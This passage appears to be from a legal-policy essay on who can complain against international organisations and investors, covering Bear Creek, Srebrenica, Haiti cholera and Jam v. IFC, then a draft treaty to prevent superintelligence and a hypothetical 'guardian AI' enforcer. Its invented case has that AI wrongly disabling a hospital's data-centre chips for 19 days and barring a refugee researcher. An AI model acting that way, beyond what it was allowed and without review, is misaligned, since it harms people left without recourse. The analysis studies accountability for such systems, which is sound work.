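A firm secretly making weapons could use a lawsuit to gain time and remove the evidence, which is a good reason to stop companies from blocking an inspection. That reason does not apply to a claim for compensation after the inspectors have left. The seabed chamber, too, protected NORI without stopping the inquiry. Operators of nuclear plants are in a similar position to those of chemical plants, because the International Atomic Energy Agency makes its inspection agreements with states, not operators.

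### The people living near the mine

Critics object that investors have better access to international justice than the people their projects harm. Bear Creek, a Canadian company, planned a silver mine in the Puno region of southern Peru. Many Aymara people living nearby feared it would pollute their land and water. After large protests in 2011, in which several people died, the government withdrew the company's right to mine there.

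Bear Creek took Peru to arbitration under a trade agreement between Canada and Peru. In 2017 the tribunal awarded it 18.2 million dollars plus interest because Peru had withdrawn the company's mining rights without giving it a hearing. Bear Creek had sought roughly 520 million. A local organisation could send the tribunal a written submission but was not a party. One arbitrator, Philippe Sands, would have halved the award because the company had done too little to win local people's support. If the mine had gone ahead and poisoned their water, those people could not have brought an arbitration claim against Bear Creek. They could have petitioned the Inter-American Commission against Peru, normally after exhausting local remedies.

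States can sometimes bring a counterclaim when an investor sues them. In 2017 a tribunal ordered the American oil company Burlington to pay Ecuador about 42 million dollars, mostly for environmental damage. The money went to the state, and the residents of the polluted areas had no right to a share of it.

The objection is also geographical. According to HSF Kramer, 45 per cent of the investors in ICSID's new cases came from Western Europe, and only 2 per cent each from South America and sub-Saharan Africa. States in those two regions were the respondents in 42 per cent of the cases. This resembles the pattern that Carlos Calvo complained about in the nineteenth century, although foreign powers then used warships to press claims that investors now take to arbitrators.

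In the seabed mining dispute, NORI obtained a court order about six weeks after it sued. Conservation groups and Pacific islanders who fear damage from mining cannot sue the ISA in the chamber themselves and would need a member state to do it. A state might also sue another state over damage to the seabed without being harmed itself, as The Gambia did over the Rohingya, but the book chapter *Standing to Bring Claims for Environmental Harm in Areas beyond National Jurisdiction* says there is likely to be disagreement about when this is allowed. In September 2026, two conservation groups turned to the American courts instead and sued the agency handling TMC USA's application, accusing it of withholding documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).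 That case concerns US procedure, so it cannot settle whether the ISA is protecting the seabed properly.

Defenders of investment arbitration reply that investors take a particular risk. A company cannot move a mine or a power station once it is built, and a government that courted the company may then be tempted to change the terms. Advance consent to arbitration makes the government's promises more believable, so more companies should be willing to invest. Defenders also say that arbitration takes the politics out of these disputes, because the investor no longer has to ask its government for help and a small country can argue about the law with a company without facing pressure from a powerful state.

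The evidence for both benefits is weaker than the theory. Brazil has attracted a great deal of foreign investment without ever ratifying a treaty that lets investors sue it. In 2021, the economists Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki combined the results of many earlier studies and found that investment treaties had almost no effect on the amount of investment. In a 2018 study of American diplomacy, Geoffrey Gertz, Srividya Jandhyala and Lauge Poulsen found no sign that US officials intervened less often for investors who could go to arbitration.

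Even if arbitration worked as its defenders hope, that would justify giving investors a forum but not denying one to the people of Puno. Like investors, they are tied to a place and depend on a government's promises, and they have less money than a mining company to spend on getting the government to listen. Letting them bring claims would make projects slower and more expensive, which is probably one reason neither investors nor governments have pressed for it.

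## Immunity from national courts and complaint offices inside organisations

The people of Puno could at least have gone to Peru's courts if Bear Creek had polluted their water. People harmed by an international organisation usually cannot go to national courts, because the organisation is immune. In return for this immunity, organisations are supposed to offer another way to complain, and many do, but victims can rarely force them to offer one.

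### The promise in the 1946 convention

Governments gave organisations immunity mainly so that no single country could control them through its courts. If local judges could hear claims against the UN, a hostile government might use a lawsuit to freeze a mission's bank account, and courts in two countries could give the UN contradictory orders. August Reinisch, the Austrian law professor who prepared the International Law Commission's new guidelines on disputes with organisations, defends immunity on these grounds. But his *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (2025) also records several governments' warnings that immunity can lead to a denial of justice.

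The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly gives up its immunity in a particular case. Foreign states have less protection, and in many countries a supplier can now sue a foreign government over an unpaid bill. As the Commission member Mario Oyarzábal points out, an organisation can also sue a private party in the same courts where it is immune from suit (Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal*).

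Section 29 of the convention contains the matching promise that the UN "shall make provisions for appropriate modes of settlement" of disputes over contracts and "other disputes of a private law character". These are the kinds of dispute that people and companies have with each other, for example over an unpaid invoice or a car accident.

The UN keeps this promise for many routine claims. Its commercial contracts normally provide for arbitration, and someone hit by a UN lorry can file a claim with the peacekeeping mission. A board of UN staff usually decides the claim, and since 1998 the General Assembly has capped the payment for an injury or death at 50,000 dollars. The UN's standard agreement with countries that host peacekeepers also provides for a more independent commission, but none has ever sat. The UN and the host government would each choose one member and would choose the chair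 together.

The UN itself decides whether a claim has a "private law character". If it decides that a claim does not, the claimant cannot appeal. Only a member state can challenge that reading of the convention, through the advisory procedure at the International Court of Justice.

### Whether immunity depends on an alternative

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were computer programmers who worked for more than a decade at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt. Outside firms employed them and hired them out to the agency. When the work ended in 1990, they asked a German labour court to declare that they had become the agency's own employees under German law. The German courts accepted the agency's immunity and refused to hear the case.

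The two men then complained against Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Waite and Kennedy* (1999), the court ruled that immunity could be compatible with the right to a court, and it unanimously found no violation. An important factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights", and the judges thought they did. The men could have gone to the agency's appeals board, which was independent of its management, or claimed damages from the firms that had employed them. The board heard only staff disputes, and whether the men were staff was itself in dispute, but the judges reasoned that the board could have decided that question.

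The judges therefore accepted an alternative that the men had not tried and that might have turned them away. Even so, the ruling gave organisations a reason to set up proper staff tribunals, because a national court might ignore their immunity if they had none. In 2005, for example, France's highest civil court let a former employee sue the African Development Bank because the bank had no tribunal to hear his complaint when it dismissed him in 1995.

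The UN's Human Rights Committee has since applied a similar test. According to Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, the Committee stated in *M.L.D. v. Philippines* that organisations must provide reasonable alternative means of settling labour disputes with their staff, and that the alternative must not amount to arbitrariness or a denial of justice. This is a modest standard, and the Committee could apply it only indirectly, in a complaint against a state. Rolf Einar Fife chaired the International Law Commission's drafting committee, which drew heavily on the case.

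### Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran the town of Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area, and killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. A Dutch battalion under UN command had been there to protect them. In 2007 ten women who had lost relatives, and a foundation representing about 6,000 more, sued the UN and the Netherlands in The Hague. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012.

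The relatives took the Netherlands to the European Court of Human Rights and relied on *Waite and Kennedy*. The programmers in that case had been able to go elsewhere, but the relatives had no other way to pursue the UN. The court accepted this but declared the case inadmissible in 2013. It held that the lack of an alternative did not automatically make immunity a violation of the right to a court. It stressed that the Security Council had authorised the mission under its powers to keep the peace, and reasoned that individual states could interfere with such missions if national courts could judge them. It added that the UN's failure to provide a claims procedure was not the Netherlands' fault.

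Together, the two rulings protect an employee in a contract dispute better than the family of someone killed in a massacre. The judges had a reason for the difference, since a court that second-guesses a commander during a war could make governments less willing to send troops. That might explain why a court would hesitate to find the UN negligent, but not why the UN should be free to offer no complaint procedure at all, even one it runs itself after the war has ended.

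The relatives' claim against the Netherlands continued, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men who had taken refuge inside the Dutch compound. The judges estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving if the soldiers had let them stay, so the state had to pay 10 per cent of the families' losses. The families of the thousands of other victims received nothing from this ruling.

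### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, near a camp of UN peacekeepers. They had come from Nepal, where the disease was circulating. Sewage from the camp had entered a tributary of the Artibonite, a river that many people used for drinking and washing. The epidemic made about 820,000 people ill and killed nearly 10,000.

In November 2011 lawyers filed claims with the UN for 5,000 victims, asking for compensation, a public apology, and investment in clean water and sanitation. The UN replied fifteen months later, in February 2013. It said the claims were "not receivable" under section 29 because considering them would involve a review of "political and policy matters", but did not explain which policies it meant.

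The lawyers saw the claims as ordinary negligence, since a private company that let its sewage flow into a river would face the same kind of lawsuit. That is the more natural reading of section 29. The UN accepts claims for road accidents, which weakens any reply that the location and running of a peacekeeping camp are part of its public mission, since the same would be true of driving a UN lorry. The number of victims may better explain why the UN treated these claims differently. With a cap of 50,000 dollars for each death, payments for the deaths alone could have reached about 500 million dollars.

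Victims sued in New York in October 2013. They argued that the UN could not rely on its immunity under the convention after breaking its promise in section 29. A federal appeals court rejected this in August 2016, because the convention does not make immunity conditional on that promise and the UN loses its immunity only by expressly waiving it. A second group of victims argued that the UN had waived its immunity by accepting liability for peacekeepers' wrongs in earlier documents, but they also lost.

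Philip Alston, then a UN human rights expert, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating" in 2016. That December the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised to Haitians for not doing enough about the cholera outbreak and its spread. He announced a plan to raise 400 million dollars in voluntary contributions to fight the disease and help those affected, but the UN did not accept legal liability. By 2020 it had raised about 5 per cent of the total. Publicity and pressure from inside the UN led to the apology but gave victims no right to payment.

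### Fishermen against the International Finance Corporation

American law gives some organisations less protection than it gives the UN. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, lent $450 million to a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local fishermen and farmers said the plant had polluted the air and water and damaged their livelihoods. They first went to the IFC's own complaint office, which found in 2013 that the corporation had supervised the project inadequately. The IFC's management disputed much of the office's report, and in 2015 the fishermen and farmers sued in Washington, where the corporation is based.

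In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court interpreted a 1945 statute that gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. American courts hardly ever heard cases against foreign governments in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them over commercial activities. The Court held by seven votes to one that organisations have the immunity that governments have now. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, fearing that lawsuits would discourage organisations from lending in poor countries. The majority replied that states could give an organisation broader immunity in its founding treaty. The UN already has broader immunity under a 1946 convention, so the ruling did not help Haitians seeking to sue it.

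The exception for commercial activity did not help the villagers much, because it applies only if the lawsuit is based on conduct with a sufficient connection to the United States. The villagers pointed to decisions that IFC officials had made in Washington, but the lower courts held that the lawsuit was based on how the plant operated in India. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in April 2022. After seven years, no court had examined whether the IFC was responsible for the damage.

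Lawsuits over many development projects would face the same obstacle, because the bank's staff approve the loan in Washington and the harm happens elsewhere. The 2019 ruling is more useful to a supplier or investor whose dealings with an organisation take place in the United States.

### The International Law Commission's guidelines

The International Law Commission has tried to restate both halves of the 1946 bargain for organisations in general. The University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted twelve draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026. The last six concern disputes with private parties, which include people and companies. Guidelines are recommendations and are not binding by themselves.

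Under Guideline 9, the immunity of organisations "is to be respected" by states so that organisations can work independently and effectively. This includes immunity from being sued and from having property seized. Under Guideline 10, organisations should not use immunity to prevent a dispute from being settled at all. They must try to resolve their disputes with private parties and "shall make provision for appropriate modes" of doing so.

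This wording comes from section 29, and the guideline follows a recent agreement between Canada and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which is based in Montreal. Fife explains that section 29 covers only contracts and private law, whereas the guideline has no such limit. An organisation that accepted the guideline could therefore not dismiss thousands of cholera claims merely by saying that they raised policy questions. It would still have some freedom in handling them, because it would have to provide a suitable procedure but would not have to reach a settlement.

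Guideline 11, on access to justice, calls for wider access to courts or to "reasonable alternative means", the judges' phrase in *Waite and Kennedy*. Its examples are arbitration and staff tribunals, but an ombudsperson could also qualify. The alternative must be effective and must not amount to arbitrariness or a denial of justice. The guideline does not require an organisation to waive its immunity.

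Under guideline 12, any procedure that works like a court must meet the requirements of the rule of law and human rights, including independent and impartial adjudicators and due process. Oyarzábal had also asked the Commission to list accessibility, because poverty, language or distance can prevent people from using a procedure that is formally open to them, but the drafters left that part unchanged.

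Much of the argument inside the Commission was about whether to use "should" or "shall". In legal drafting, "shall" normally states a duty and "should" gives advice. Some members wanted "should" throughout, since guidelines are only recommendations. Others feared that "should" would make immunity look optional, although treaties already require states to respect it. The phrase "is to be respected" in guideline 9 was a compromise, stronger than "should" but weaker than "shall". Guideline 10 uses "shall" because it draws on treaties that already bind organisations.

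Oyarzábal wanted "shall" for both immunity and the right of access to justice, so that neither would look weaker. The final text uses the stronger word for what organisations owe in return for immunity. This may matter less than it seems. A claimant can rely on "shall" where it repeats an existing treaty duty such as section 29, although section 29 has contained the word since 1946 and it did not help the Haitians. Where the guideline goes beyond the treaties, an organisation can answer that it never agreed to the extra duty.

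The drafters also had to decide how far to treat individuals like states. Reinisch's original guideline 8 copied the guideline for disputes with states, which leaves the parties free to choose any suitable method of settlement. Oyarzábal objected that this freedom favours the stronger side. A villager usually cannot afford arbitration, and Austria had told the Commission that private parties and organisations hardly ever use it because of the cost. Mediation often takes place in an office that the organisation created, and the organisation may appoint the members of its claims boards.

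In response, the drafters added that the parties should settle disputes with "due regard" for their respective positions and any "possible disparity between them". The word "disparity" came from a judge's declaration in the 2012 advisory opinion on a staff dispute at the International Fund for Agricultural Development, in which only the employer could appeal. Fife says that the clause also covers cases in which the private party is the stronger one, such as a large contractor in a dispute with a small organisation. The clause sets no consequence for a disparity. A requirement to pay a poor claimant's legal costs, or to let someone outside the organisation choose the mediator, would have given claimants more to rely on.

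On 26 October 2026, governments began debating the Commission's latest work in the General Assembly's legal committee (UN Sixth Committee, *Report of the International Law Commission*, 2026). They and the organisations have until 1 December 2027 to send written comments (International Law Commission, *Seventy-seventh Session*, 2026). The Commission can still change the text before it adopts a final version.

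In earlier debates, governments had broadly supported work on private claims. *Second report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2024) reports that in 2023 most delegations considered such disputes of great practical importance, and only China wanted to limit the project to international disputes. The Netherlands spoke of finding "a delicate balance" between immunity and access to a remedy. A year later, Malaysia said that immunity must not obstruct access to justice, and Guatemala said that it must never override due process. These comments all predate the wording adopted in 2026, and supporting a balance in general is easier than supporting a procedure that member states would have to pay for.

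### Offices that hear complaints from outsiders

Many organisations already have complaint offices. Frontex has one, and the UN has an Ombudsperson for its al-Qaeda sanctions list. Complaining to such an office is often much easier than going to court. Three of these offices differ in what they can do with a complaint.

| Office | Who may complain | Who appoints the members | What the office can do |
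|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people in the borrowing country with a shared concern about a Bank project | The Bank's executive directors | Investigate with the directors' approval and report its findings |
| Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files | Any person or organisation, about data concerning them | Interpol's General Assembly | Order Interpol to correct or delete the data |
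| UN Human Rights Advisory Panel in Kosovo, closed in 2016 | Anyone who claimed that the UN mission had violated their rights | The head of the mission, on the proposal of the European Court of Human Rights' president | Give an opinion and recommend a remedy |

The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after years of protest over the Sardar Sarovar dam in India, which displaced large numbers of people. The Panel examines whether the Bank has followed its own policies, for example on resettlement, and whether a failure to do so has caused or could cause serious harm. It does not judge the borrowing government. A complaint must come from at least two people, such as two neighbours, which keeps out purely individual grievances. They may use a representative, and they must first raise the problem with Bank staff.

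The Panel's three members serve a single five-year term and may never work for the Bank afterwards, so they have little reason to please its management. But the Panel cannot stop a project or award compensation. After an investigation, management proposes a plan to correct the problems, and the executive directors, who represent the member governments, decide whether to approve it. In its first 25 years, the Panel received about 130 complaints and investigated roughly a quarter of them.

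The World Bank's Inspection Panel has the most influence while the Bank is still paying out the loan. The first complaint, in 1994, concerned the planned Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project the following year. In June 2023 the Panel received a complaint about a tourism project around Ruaha National Park in Tanzania. Villagers faced eviction and accused rangers of killings, beatings and seizing cattle. The Bank suspended payments in April 2024, and the project ended ahead of schedule that November. The Panel found serious failures in how the Bank had prepared and supervised the project, and in April 2025 the directors approved a plan to help the affected communities. The complaint helped stop the project, but the families of the dead still had no right to compensation from the Bank.

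The commission at Interpol, the international police organisation, has more power over a much narrower subject. Interpol circulates red notices, which are requests for police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest someone wanted by a member country. It published more than 15,000 in 2024. Its constitution forbids it to intervene in political matters, but some governments have used red notices to pursue dissidents and business rivals.

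Anyone can ask the commission, free of charge, whether Interpol holds data about them and ask for that data to be deleted. The commission's decisions have been binding on Interpol since 2017. Five of its seven members decide these requests, and they include lawyers with expertise in data protection and human rights. But member countries nominate and elect these members, and the government that supplied the data can restrict what the applicant sees.

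A person whose complaint is rejected by Interpol's commission has almost no other recourse. The commission can reconsider a decision if new facts emerge, but there is no appeal. Interpol issued a red notice for Oussama El Omari, an American who had run a free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates, after a court there convicted him in his absence. When the commission refused to delete the notice, he sued Interpol in New York. In 2022 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because Interpol was immune.

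Interpol may also delete a notice too late to prevent an arrest. Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, at Casablanca airport in July 2021 because of a red notice that China had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice within weeks of the arrest, after receiving new information, but Morocco kept him in prison until February 2025 while China sought his extradition. Neither Interpol nor its commission could order his release, and the commission has no power to award compensation for an arrest.

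The UN's human rights panel in Kosovo had the widest remit of the three. After the 1999 war, the UN mission governed the territory with its own police, courts and prisons, and people there could not sue it at the European Court of Human Rights. The mission created the panel in 2006 to hear complaints about violations of the main human rights treaties. The panel was separate from the later one for the EU's mission. Its three members were international lawyers. It received 527 complaints, many from families who said that the UN police had failed to investigate killings and disappearances.

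One complaint came from 138 Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian people. A mob had destroyed their neighbourhood in Mitrovica in 1999, and they had moved to camps near a disused lead smelter. The UN mission had known since 2000 that lead pollution in the area endangered health. Tests in 2004 found dangerous levels of lead in the children's blood, but some families stayed in contaminated camps for years afterwards.

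In 2006 the families' lawyers asked the UN for compensation through its procedure for private claims, and in 2008 they also complained to the panel. In 2009 the mission changed the panel's rules to bar complaints that the claims procedure might cover, so the panel had to put the case aside in 2010. In July 2011 the UN rejected the compensation claims because, in its view, they concerned how the mission had carried out its mandate and were not private law claims. The panel could then reopen the case, more than a year after putting it aside.

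In February 2016 the panel found that the mission had violated many of the complainants' rights, including the right to life. The panel recommended a public acknowledgement and compensation for each complainant. In May 2017 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, expressed "profound regret" and announced a voluntary fund for projects to help the Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian communities. The UN did not compensate the complainants, and governments gave almost nothing to the fund.

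The UN mission in Kosovo risked little by letting almost anyone there complain, because it remained free to ignore the result. Binding decisions carry more risk, so organisations usually limit who can ask for them or what they can cover. Interpol's commission can make binding decisions only about data. The UN's staff tribunals, which replaced an older system in 2009, can order the organisation to pay compensation, but they are open only to current and former staff and people claiming through them. A UN official in Kosovo who unfairly lost a job could therefore get a binding award, while a child poisoned in one of the camps could get only a recommendation.

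## Who could complain about a guardian AI under existing proposals

No guardian AI exists, and the most detailed text for a global AI enforcer leaves enforcement to governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a fifteen-article treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that such AI would probably cause human extinction, and they accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel web version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that its drafters are not experts in international law, so some gaps in the text may be oversights.

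### The draft superintelligence agreement

The agreement would work mainly by controlling specialised computer chips. Countries that join, called Parties, would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Nobody could train an AI using more than 10^24 calculations. For training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse.

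An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and write the detailed rules, which either Council member could veto. If the technical body thought it could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off, even without proof that the owner had broken a rule. Article VII also allows a mechanism for the Council to disable chips remotely. A guardian AI could take over much of this work if the Council let it assess the chips and send the signal to disable them.

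Only a Party may use the complaint procedure in Article XI. A government can raise "concerns regarding the implementation of this Agreement", including another Party's suspected violation or misuse of force. The other government has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining government can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council can respond to a violation by ordering more monitoring, taking away AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending force. The listed responses do not include compensation, and the Council has no deadline for its ruling.

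The procedure in Article XI suits a dispute between two governments better than a complaint about the coalition itself. Scher and colleagues modelled parts of it on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose *Settlement of Disputes* article expressly covers disputes between a member state and the organisation and provides for referral to the International Court of Justice by mutual consent. Article XI has neither provision, and although its wording is broad enough for a government to object to something the technical body did, only another government has a duty to reply.

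Article XII allows a Party to use force when there is "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence or is about to. The Party may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, but the action must be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, a last resort. The evidence standard may be easier to meet than it sounds, because under Article II the coalition is to assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

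The attacking government must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The Council then reviews the action. The Council's two members are the United States and China, so if either carried out the action, the Council could not find against that government without its own vote. The other Parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. States outside the agreement have not made that promise, but they cannot raise a concern under Article XI.

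Scher and colleagues hope that the design's short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they attack. They also think that no agreement will work without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, and those two would be unlikely to join one in which others could outvote them. These are good reasons for a small Council that acts quickly, but they do not justify denying an innocent owner a hearing once the emergency is over.

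To leave the agreement, a dissatisfied government would have to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still use force against it afterwards. The Council could amend the agreement, including the complaint procedure, without the other Parties' consent.

### Asking, reporting and complaining

Companies and individuals do have some access to the technical body. Under Article VIII, a researcher or an organisation can ask its research division whether a project is allowed, or ask it to change the definition of restricted research. A laboratory planning a program to read medical scans could therefore find out whether the program was allowed before spending any money. But the division does not have to agree to a change, and the article provides no appeal and no help for someone whose chips are already off.

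Article X protects whistleblowers. They can report violations anonymously, Parties may not punish them, and governments must offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. Its examples concern people hiding chips or training AI in secret, but its literal wording covers any violation of the agreement. An official who revealed that a military strike had been disproportionate might therefore also qualify. The Council would still decide how to respond to the information and to any government that punished the whistleblower.

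Someone with a complaint needs a way to send information, and also someone else who has a duty to consider the case and the power to correct the decision. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. They distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina, for example, tells its agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but the same document declares that it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who never gets a notice cannot enforce the rule.

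Gaikwad and colleagues test a rule partly by asking where a person can complain and who has authority to correct the harm. Under the draft agreement, a government can complain to the Council, which also has authority to correct the harm. The agreement gives a hospital nowhere to complain and gives no one authority to correct the harm it suffers. Article XII requires Parties to limit harm to "civilians and essential services" where practical, but a hospital that lost its computers in an attack could not invoke that duty.

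### Other proposals for international AI bodies

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes how proposals for such agreements have multiplied since 2023. Some include a separate body for disputes. *A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, includes an international AI tribunal. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests an "adjudication mechanism" alongside a political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and a joint laboratory.

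Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Council may have to judge its own members. Independent judges would solve that problem, but a company or a patient could bring a complaint only if the tribunal's rules on standing allowed it. The International Court of Justice, for example, is independent, but neither can sue there.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period of limits on training, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. A government could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Governments can withdraw instead of complaining, and Finke's terms make withdrawal much easier than Scher and colleagues' do. A company cannot withdraw from a treaty, so if it believed it had met the conditions for a higher limit and the organisation disagreed, it would need its government's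 help or a complaint procedure open to companies.

Finke also mentions proposals in which each country would hold keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding its key. A government could then stop work abroad without sending anyone across a border. The affected firm would have to find out which government had withheld its key, then find a court with jurisdiction over that government.

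An international AI organisation is already being set up, though with different aims. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports. The ministry describes the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and the safe, fair development of AI. On that description, it is a forum for governments and would take few coercive actions that an outsider could complain about.

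The legal scholar Jianyun Huang would give the organisation more power. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Huang proposes binding safety standards, checks on whether states comply, and some form of dispute resolution. An advisory council would give affected communities, technology developers and governments an equal voice. Huang says this would provide "procedural standing", but here that means a seat in discussions. An adviser can criticise a policy but may have no power to make anyone reconsider a particular decision.

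Huang also cites the International Space Station, whose partners have waived claims against one another, as a useful precedent for joint projects. The waiver helps partners share an expensive and risky project without suing each other after every accident. In a shared AI enforcement system, a similar waiver would remove one of the few ways of bringing a complaint that member governments might otherwise have.

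### Complaint rights in laws already adopted

The European Union's AI Act lets more people and organisations complain than the draft agreement does. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, even if they are not a victim. Article 89 is narrower. It lets companies that build products on another firm's general-purpose AI model, such as a start-up whose medical chatbot runs on a large developer's system, complain about that firm to the EU's AI Office.

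Under the Act's timetable, both articles began to apply on 2 August 2026. A complaint can only concern duties already in force, and the Act's duties take effect in stages over several years. The national authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not guarantee the complainant a decision or compensation.

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. Article 14 requires governments to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations caused by AI systems, including a way for the people affected to complain to a competent authority. The convention does not create a court. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members, and had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

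Neither text would give people much help in complaining about a guardian AI. The EU's Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and governments would probably classify a machine that prevents catastrophes as one of these. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. Europeans would therefore have less clearly defined rights to complain about a guardian AI, even one that could switch off their country's data centres, than they have to complain about recruitment software.

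### Who answers for a machine's decision

When an official signs a wrongful order, the claimant can usually tell which government or organisation the official served. If a machine makes the decision, the claimant might try to hold responsible the machine itself, the company that operates it, or the states that deployed it.

Suing a guardian AI itself would achieve little. It would need legal personality, a court with power over it, and money to pay a judgment. Its makers could also avoid liability by directing every victim to sue a system that owned nothing. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on AI agents that obey a government unless an instruction would breach a chosen treaty, calls legal personhood for such agents superfluous and potentially counterproductive. Similarly, when an Interpol police database contains a false entry, the complaint is against Interpol, which runs the database.

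A private operator is more practical to sue because it normally has assets and no immunity of its own. A claimant might win by showing that the company had installed a faulty update or ignored an alarm. The claim would be harder if the machine had worked as intended and the claimant objected to the rules governments gave it. The company would reply that it had carried out public orders, and a national court might be reluctant to review those orders in a lawsuit against a contractor.

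*Treaty-Following AI* argues that an AI agent's acts should count as acts of the state that deploys it, making that state responsible for them. It relies on an "evolutive" reading of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which means adapting the existing wording to circumstances the drafters did not foresee. Governments could also write the rule into a treaty in advance. The paper covers only agents that states deploy and leaves those of private companies for later work.

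Much would depend on whether judges classified the AI as part of the state. Under the 2001 articles, a state answers for its own officials even when they exceed their instructions. It generally does not answer for what an outside group does on its own initiative, even if the state directs or controls that group. A government whose AI shut down the wrong building would therefore be responsible if the system counted as part of the state, but could otherwise reply that nobody had ordered the shutdown. This difference could decide many cases, because a superintelligent system would often act in ways that nobody had specifically ordered.

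If states deployed the system jointly through a coalition with its own legal personality, they could say that the system's acts were the coalition's and not theirs, a problem that victims of NATO and UN operations have already faced. Scher and colleagues' draft does not specify whether the coalition would have legal personality. The usual test of effective control may not identify who is responsible for a guardian AI that no government can override, and claimants would then have to argue that the states were at fault for building or releasing it.

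### An invented case: the data-centre shutdown

Suppose the draft agreement is in force and the Council has let a guardian AI monitor and disable chips. A company in a European country that has joined the agreement runs a data centre there, with smaller linked sites in a neighbouring state that has not joined and in a territory whose government few countries recognise. The AI mistakes a hospital's analysis of medical scans for illegal training and sends a signal that disables the chips at all three sites for 19 days. No official of the European country takes part.

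The system also bars a researcher at the centre, who is a refugee, from using monitored chips anywhere. Meanwhile it overlooks a secret training project on another continent. Criminals use the resulting AI to cut off a city's water, and people die.

| Claimant | Under the draft agreement | Other routes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | May raise a concern under Article XI | International Court of Justice, against a state that has consented | The Council would be judging its own system |
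| Non-party state | None | The same court, or an advisory opinion at the General Assembly's request | Only Parties may use Article XI, and a lawsuit needs the respondent's consent |
| Owner | May ask what research is allowed | National courts, then the European Court of Human Rights, against the host state | The host state did not send the signal, and the coalition would probably have immunity |
| Shareholders | None | Investment arbitration against the host state, if they are foreign and a treaty protects them | They must show that the host state broke the treaty |
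| Hospital | None | A contract claim against the owner; a human rights complaint, if the hospital is private | The contract may excuse the owner, and the host state did not send the signal |
| Refugee researcher | May ask what research is allowed | National courts, if a national agency imposed the ban; diplomatic protection by the host state | A machine imposed the ban, and the host state may refuse to help |
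| Unrecognised territory | None without a special arrangement | A hearing in advisory proceedings, if the court invites it | It is not a Party, and the court admits only states to its cases |
| People harmed by the failure to act | None | A claim against their own state, if it ignored a warning | The agreement allows the enforcer to act but does not require it to |

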